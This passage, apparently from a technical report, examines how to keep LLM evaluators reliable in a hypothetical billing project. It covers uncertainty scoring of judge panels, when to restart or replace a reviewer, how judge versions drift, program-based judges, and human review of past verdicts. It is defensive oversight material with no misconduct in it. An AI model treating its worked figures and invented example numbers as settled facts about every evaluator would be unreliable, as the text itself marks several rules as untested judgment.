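$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \left[(1 - z_U)(1 - z_C)(1 - z_S)\right]^{1/3}$$

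The first signal, $z_U$, is high when the panel as a whole has no clear preference. The second, $z_C$, is high when judges are unsure or when their confidence doesn't match what the other judges' answers predict. The third, $z_S$, is high when small changes, such as swapping the answers or using a stricter rubric, affect the panel's preference. Each signal is a percentile, so 0.9 means it is at least as high as on 90% of reference items.

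On Chatbot Arena, the panel's majority vote was wrong on 34.3% of all items and on 19.5% of the half that SCUR ranked as safest, compared with 22.2% of the half ranked safest by the best simpler method. On multiple-choice questions, the error rate fell from 23.0% overall to 6.2% in SCUR's safest half, compared with 7.9% for the best simpler method. These improvements over simpler methods are modest, but SCUR can also flag some errors on which the judges agree. In one case, every judge chose the wrong answer, and SCUR still ranked the item as risky because the panel was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers.

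SCUR can't reliably catch a mistake that all the judges make confidently under every version of the prompt. It also requires several judges and the probabilities they assign to each verdict, which some services don't provide. Its scores only rank verdicts by how likely they are to be wrong, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of error.

The billing team could use such a ranking to decide which approvals a person should check first. The team should also have people check a random sample of all verdicts. If people checked only the riskiest ones, the measured error rate would be too high, and the team couldn't use it to correct the reviewer's pass rate.

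## When should an evaluator be refreshed or replaced?

Suppose the billing reviewer fails its anchors at change 200. The team can refresh it by restarting the same model, or replace it. Restarting helps only if the problem comes from the session. If a fresh session fails the same anchors, restarting would not fix the problem.

### What a restart gains and costs

A restart removes errors caused by a crowded context and adds errors caused by missing information. Anchan and Sen measure both on one scale. They treat a job as a chain of steps and convert the chance of failing a step, $\varepsilon(c)$, which depends on the context length $c$, into a loss:

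$$g(c) = -\ln(1 - \varepsilon(c))$$

These losses add up across steps. When errors are rare, the total is close to the expected number of errors. Let the task statement take up $c_0$ tokens, each step add $k$ tokens, and a summary take up $s$ tokens. The *attention tax* at step $t$ is the extra loss of an agent that has never restarted, compared with an agent that has just started from a summary:

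$$a_t = g(c_0 + kt) - g(c_0 + s + k)$$

The *handoff tax*, $h$, is the extra loss after a restart because the summary omitted something or got it wrong, not counting any effect of length. Frequent restarts keep the attention tax low but incur the handoff tax more often. If the loss rises by a constant $\lambda$ per token, the best number of steps between restarts in a long job is about

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{2h}{\lambda k}}$$

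Here is an example with invented numbers. Each change in the billing reviewer's context raises its chance of a wrong verdict by 0.02 percentage points, and each restart causes 0.25 extra wrong verdicts on average. The formula gives a restart interval of 50 changes. The table shows the expected number of extra wrong verdicts over all 300 changes, ignoring the length of the summaries and the errors that even a fresh reviewer would make.

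| Restart | From accumulated context | From restarts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8.97 | 0 | 8.97 |
| Every 100 changes | 2.97 | 0.50 | 3.47 |
| Every 50 changes | 1.47 | 1.25 | 2.72 |
| Every 10 changes | 0.27 | 7.25 | 7.52 |

The team wouldn't need precise estimates, because the best interval grows with the square root of the harm each restart does. If that harm were four times as large, the best interval would only double, to 100 changes. When items are unrelated, a restart does almost no harm, so a fresh session for each item is best. If accuracy holds steady up to some length and then falls, restarting long before that point gains nothing.

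Anchan and Sen tested the model on agents, not evaluators. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, keep a running balance through ledgers of 20, 50 or 100 transactions. One system used a single agent, and the other started a new agent every five transactions with a note from the previous one. The single agent got the final balance right on 49% of the 20-transaction ledgers, 4% of the 50-transaction ledgers and 0% of the 100-transaction ledgers. The system that started new agents got 64%, 18% and 10% right.

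The handoff tax was small (0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18) and may have been zero. But the task made handoffs easy, because the notes listed the last 12 transactions and no transaction depended on one further back than that, except through the balance. A reviewer's note can't be that complete, because nobody knows which old change will matter later. The model also predicted that a single agent would do better on ledgers of fewer than 10 transactions, but the experiment didn't test this.

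In an earlier pilot by Anchan and Sen, the attention tax depended on which failures were counted. The same model's calculations were about as accurate with roughly 63,000 tokens of unrelated prose before an arithmetic problem as without it. But the model omitted the required answer line in 25.5% of responses with the added prose, compared with 0% without it. A team that checks only whether its reviewer's verdicts are correct could miss a similar decline in how well the reviewer follows instructions.

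### Restarting after a failed attempt

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, makes the case for restarting whenever an agent fails a task and tries again. If the failed attempt stays in the context, it may mislead the next one. Let $p_0$ be the chance of success in a clean context and $p_1$ the chance after a failure in the same context. The chances of succeeding within $K$ attempts are

$$P_{\text{same}} = 1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}, \qquad P_{\text{clean}} = 1 - (1-p_0)^K$$

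With $p_0 = 0.761$ and $p_1 = 0.113$, three attempts succeed 81.2% of the time in the same context and 98.6% of the time with clean restarts. Clean restarts succeed more often whenever $p_0$ is greater than $p_1$ and there are at least two attempts. The proof has this inequality reversed, apparently by mistake, but the result follows once it is corrected.

Yang calculated the 98.6% rather than measuring it. A coding agent called Verdent solved 76.1% of a set of real software problems on its first attempt and 81.2% within three. Yang chose $p_1$ to match the second figure, so the model's close fit to that figure is not evidence of contamination. Differences in difficulty between the problems would explain the figures just as well. An agent that could never solve 19% of the problems, and solved each of the others 94% of the time, would produce the same two results without contamination.

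Yang's other data support that explanation. The agent USEagent, which did restart fresh, solved 33.2% of its problems on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas the clean-restart formula predicts 86.7% within five. Another agent fell short of the formula by 35 percentage points. Clearing a failed attempt is still a sensible precaution, but these data don't show how much it helps.

The arithmetic also doesn't apply to verdicts. A coding agent can stop when the tests pass, so one success in three attempts is enough. A reviewer that gives three verdicts has no such test for choosing between them, because a wrong approval looks the same as a right one. If each verdict had a 76.1% chance of being right and the errors were independent, at least one of the three would be right 98.6% of the time, but a majority vote would be right only 86% of the time.

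The errors in repeated verdicts are usually not independent, so asking an evaluator again may not correct a wrong verdict. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had models judge the same answer pairs several times. Among the Qwen3 models, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94 on one test set. Voting over five verdicts raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Clean retries are suited to visible failures, such as a malformed verdict or a timeout.

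### What should trigger a restart?

A team needs a rule for when to restart an evaluator, because the evaluator can't be relied on to signal that it needs a restart. The table lists six possible triggers. None of the studies compared these triggers on the same evaluator.

| Trigger | Supporting evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Every item | Temkit found that earlier verdicts shift later ones | The shift may not make verdicts less accurate, and related items lose their shared history |
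| A token limit | Some small judges got worse on longer inputs | Nobody has established a limit for strong evaluators |
| A compaction | Summaries often drop rules, and agents then break them | Restoring the rules word for word may be enough |
| A changed rule | Agents in *Experience Rot* kept using old habits after a change | Strong models with an explicit notice made almost no errors |
| A tool fault | None; this rests on judgment | A restart doesn't repair the tool |
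| A failed anchor check | Li showed that anchors can reveal a change in the judge | A restart helps only if the session is the cause |

Token limits are common because software can apply them without any information about the work. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, lists four tools that summarize when they reach a limit, including OpenAI's Codex CLI. Another tool, Prometheus, clears its messages before each retry.

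The effect of resetting at a fixed context limit varies by task. Su, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *When History Is Multimodal*, tested search agents that discarded all but their most recent history whenever the context reached 64,000 tokens. On four text benchmarks, these agents answered 73.7% of questions correctly, compared with 69.0% for agents that kept everything. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 59.8% to 71.3%. On two benchmarks that involved searching images, discarding the history lowered accuracy by 2.6 and 1.5 points. Su and colleagues suggest that a reset gives a search agent another attempt after a false start but removes evidence it may need later. After a reset, a reviewer can rerun a test but can't recover the reasons for an earlier approval unless someone recorded them.

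A better time to restart may be when a piece of work is finished, because the summary then has less unfinished work to carry over. In *CTXAgent*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) gave seven current models tools for compacting their own context and a paragraph of advice that recommended doing so at task boundaries. The sessions mixed programming tasks with facts and standing rules that the models had to remember. Without the tools, contexts grew to between 230,000 and 430,000 tokens. With the tools, most of the strongest models kept their contexts mostly below 100,000 tokens, usually without a significant drop in score.

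This result is more encouraging than the tests of open models by Li and colleagues, in which the software had to prompt the model with a short rubric at regular intervals. But two of the seven models never compacted, and the models that did were working on tasks, not judging. It is also easier for a model to detect that a task has ended than that its verdicts have got worse. Software can also refresh the context at certain points in the work without asking the model. *AION* (2026), a system for analyzing time series, refreshes its agents' shared context after a major change of strategy and before the final review.

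After a compaction, a new session should start from the current rules and the original record, not from the latest summary. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that repeated compaction can only discard more information.

A faulty tool should be repaired before the evaluator is replaced, because a fresh billing reviewer at change 211 would receive the same empty test report. There is still a reason to restart the reviewer after the repair, because its old context contains a series of reports that look clean. No experiment has tested whether such reports bias later verdicts.

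For the billing project, the team could reasonably restart the evaluator after each finished module, rule change, compaction or repaired tool fault. A token limit would trigger a restart only if none of these happened first. Each new session would receive the current rules, any open questions and a way to search earlier changes. This policy rests partly on judgment, and the team could use anchors to check whether it works.

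### Replacing one model with another

A newer or larger model may not be a better judge. Yang and colleagues compared four Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. In 18 comparisons between neighboring models, only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters gave a robust gain, on two datasets. On the harder one, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. None of the nine MiniMax comparisons showed a significant difference.

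Several small gains can still add up. On the same dataset, the largest Qwen3 model reached 67.8%, and GLM-5.1, from a different developer, reached 90.0%. But on another dataset, the largest Qwen3 model scored 76.9%, slightly below the smallest at 77.9%. No judge was best on every dataset, so a team has to test a replacement on its own kind of work.

A replacement can also change the standard without changing the average much. Zhang and Yang compared old and new versions of three open models as judges of research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so shifting all its scores by a fixed amount could not correct them. Changing the version replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in each judge's top 30%. Some of this was noise, because a single version also changes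 its selections between runs.

One proposal is to test a new version of the judge with about 200 calls on anchor items before using it. The team withholds the new judge if more than half its scores are the same value, or if it barely separates good anchors from bad ones. If the new judge changes the order of items more than repeated runs of either version do, the team keeps the old judge or rescores the earlier items. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, and the shift changes more than 10% of pass/fail decisions, the team adjusts the scores.

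Zhang and Yang formalized these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the rule needs further testing. A strict reading would also require rescoring with Qwen, because its ranks moved by more than the noise, although Zhang and Yang treat the change mainly as a shift in leniency. When they applied the rule to the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, it correctly identified a change in strictness but understated its size. The two versions disagreed on whether to pass 12.5% of anchors and 33% of a larger set of proposals. Adjusting the scores reduced disagreement on the larger set to 19%.

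To compare scores from before and after replacing a judge, the team needs both judges to score the same items. Suppose the first billing reviewer passed 90% of changes before change 240 and the second passes 80% afterward. The coding agents may have got worse, or the second reviewer may be stricter. To find out, the team gives both reviewers the same 100 past changes, in fresh sessions with the same rules. The first passes 90 and the second passes 81, so replacing the reviewer accounts for about nine points of the ten-point drop.

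The team can also use the shared items to find out which reviewer is more accurate. Suppose the first reviewer alone passed 12 of the 100 changes and the second alone passed 3. People need to check only those 15 to compare the two, because both reviewers gave the same verdict on the other 85. If the second was right on 11 of the 15 and the first on 4, the second gave seven more correct verdicts per 100. Both may be wrong on some of the other 85, so the team also needs some items with known answers. It should run this comparison while the old model is still available, since the provider may withdraw it.

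### Replacing the model with a program

A program has no context to fill up and gives the same verdict on the same data every time. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested both programs and a language model as judges of agents that use desktop software. On 120 tasks that people had also judged, the programs matched the human verdict 113 times and the model matched it 95 times.

Much of the difference came from the evidence each had. The model read the agent's actions and selected screenshots, while the programs read the application's state. If an agent typed two words into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells, the screenshot could look almost right, but a program that read the cells would find the mistake. A language model with tools to read the same data might have reduced the difference.

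The programs also needed help from a language model. Wei and colleagues ran them on 450 practice tasks and had a model evaluator look for disagreements. They found 76 cases where the program was at fault and repaired 68 of them. On the 120 test tasks, the programs agreed with people 85.2% of the time before this process and 94.1% after it. A language model can therefore be more useful for finding faults in a program than for giving every verdict itself.

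Programs can't fully check some kinds of work. Wei and colleagues set aside 17 generated tasks for this reason, so their comparison doesn't cover the cases that suit programs least. In a drawing application, for example, a program can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but may not be able to determine whether the arrow appears to connect the boxes. In the billing project, a program can count the tests that ran and simulate a failed payment to check whether the software retries it. It can't easily assess whether an error message would confuse a customer, or detect a kind of harm that its author didn't foresee. Programs also go out of date, as the hard-coded requirements in *AgentProofBench* did, so someone has to review them when a rule changes.

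### When a person is needed

None of these studies tested when a person should take over, so these recommendations are based on judgment. When the rules conflict and nobody has set a priority, a person with authority over the project has to decide which rule takes precedence, because a better model can't supply a decision the team hasn't made. People also have to set and update the anchor labels, or the team would be comparing one model's labels with another's. If both a fresh session and a different model fail the anchors, a person should judge that kind of work until the team finds an evaluator that passes.

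If a change could do serious damage that the team can't easily undo, such as charging thousands of customers twice, it should need a person's approval even if the evaluator has a good record. People also make mistakes and disagree, so the team may want two of them to judge such a change independently.

### Verdicts already issued

Refreshing or replacing an evaluator doesn't correct its earlier verdicts. Before correcting them, the team has to work out which ones are in doubt. This usually depends on what made the evaluator unreliable. The test tool broke at change 210, so every approval since then that relied on a test report needs another review. Earlier approvals of retries also need another review because retries are now banned, even though those approvals were correct under the old rule.

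A failed anchor check gives less precise information about when the decline began. If the reviewer passed its anchors at change 100 and failed them at change 200, the decline may have begun anywhere in between. With a saved copy of the session from change 150, the team can run the anchors there and halve the range. Small anchor sets give noisy results, so the range should include some changes from before the apparent start of the decline.

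The team can then begin with the verdicts most likely to be wrong, which are the approvals if the reviewer became too lenient. Suppose 10 of the 100 doubtful changes are faulty and the reviewer's specificity had fallen to 0.6. It would have approved about four faulty changes, along with more than 80 sound ones. The team could start with approvals that affect payments and check a random sample of the rest to estimate how many faults remain.

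A change of judge may not require rescoring everything either. In a simulation with the two Qwen versions, Zhang and Yang tried to predict which proposals the new version would put in its top 30%. Rescoring 80 to 150 proposals raised the prediction's F1 from 0.78 to 0.90–0.94. This F1 measures agreement with the new judge, not whether the new judge is right, so the improvement is useful only if the new judge is better than the old one.

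An evaluator judging a change again should not see the old verdict, since old scores influence new ones. The team should still keep that verdict on file, with the model version, the rules in force and the evidence used. If the team finds another fault at change 280, it can use those records to identify which verdicts the fault could have affected.
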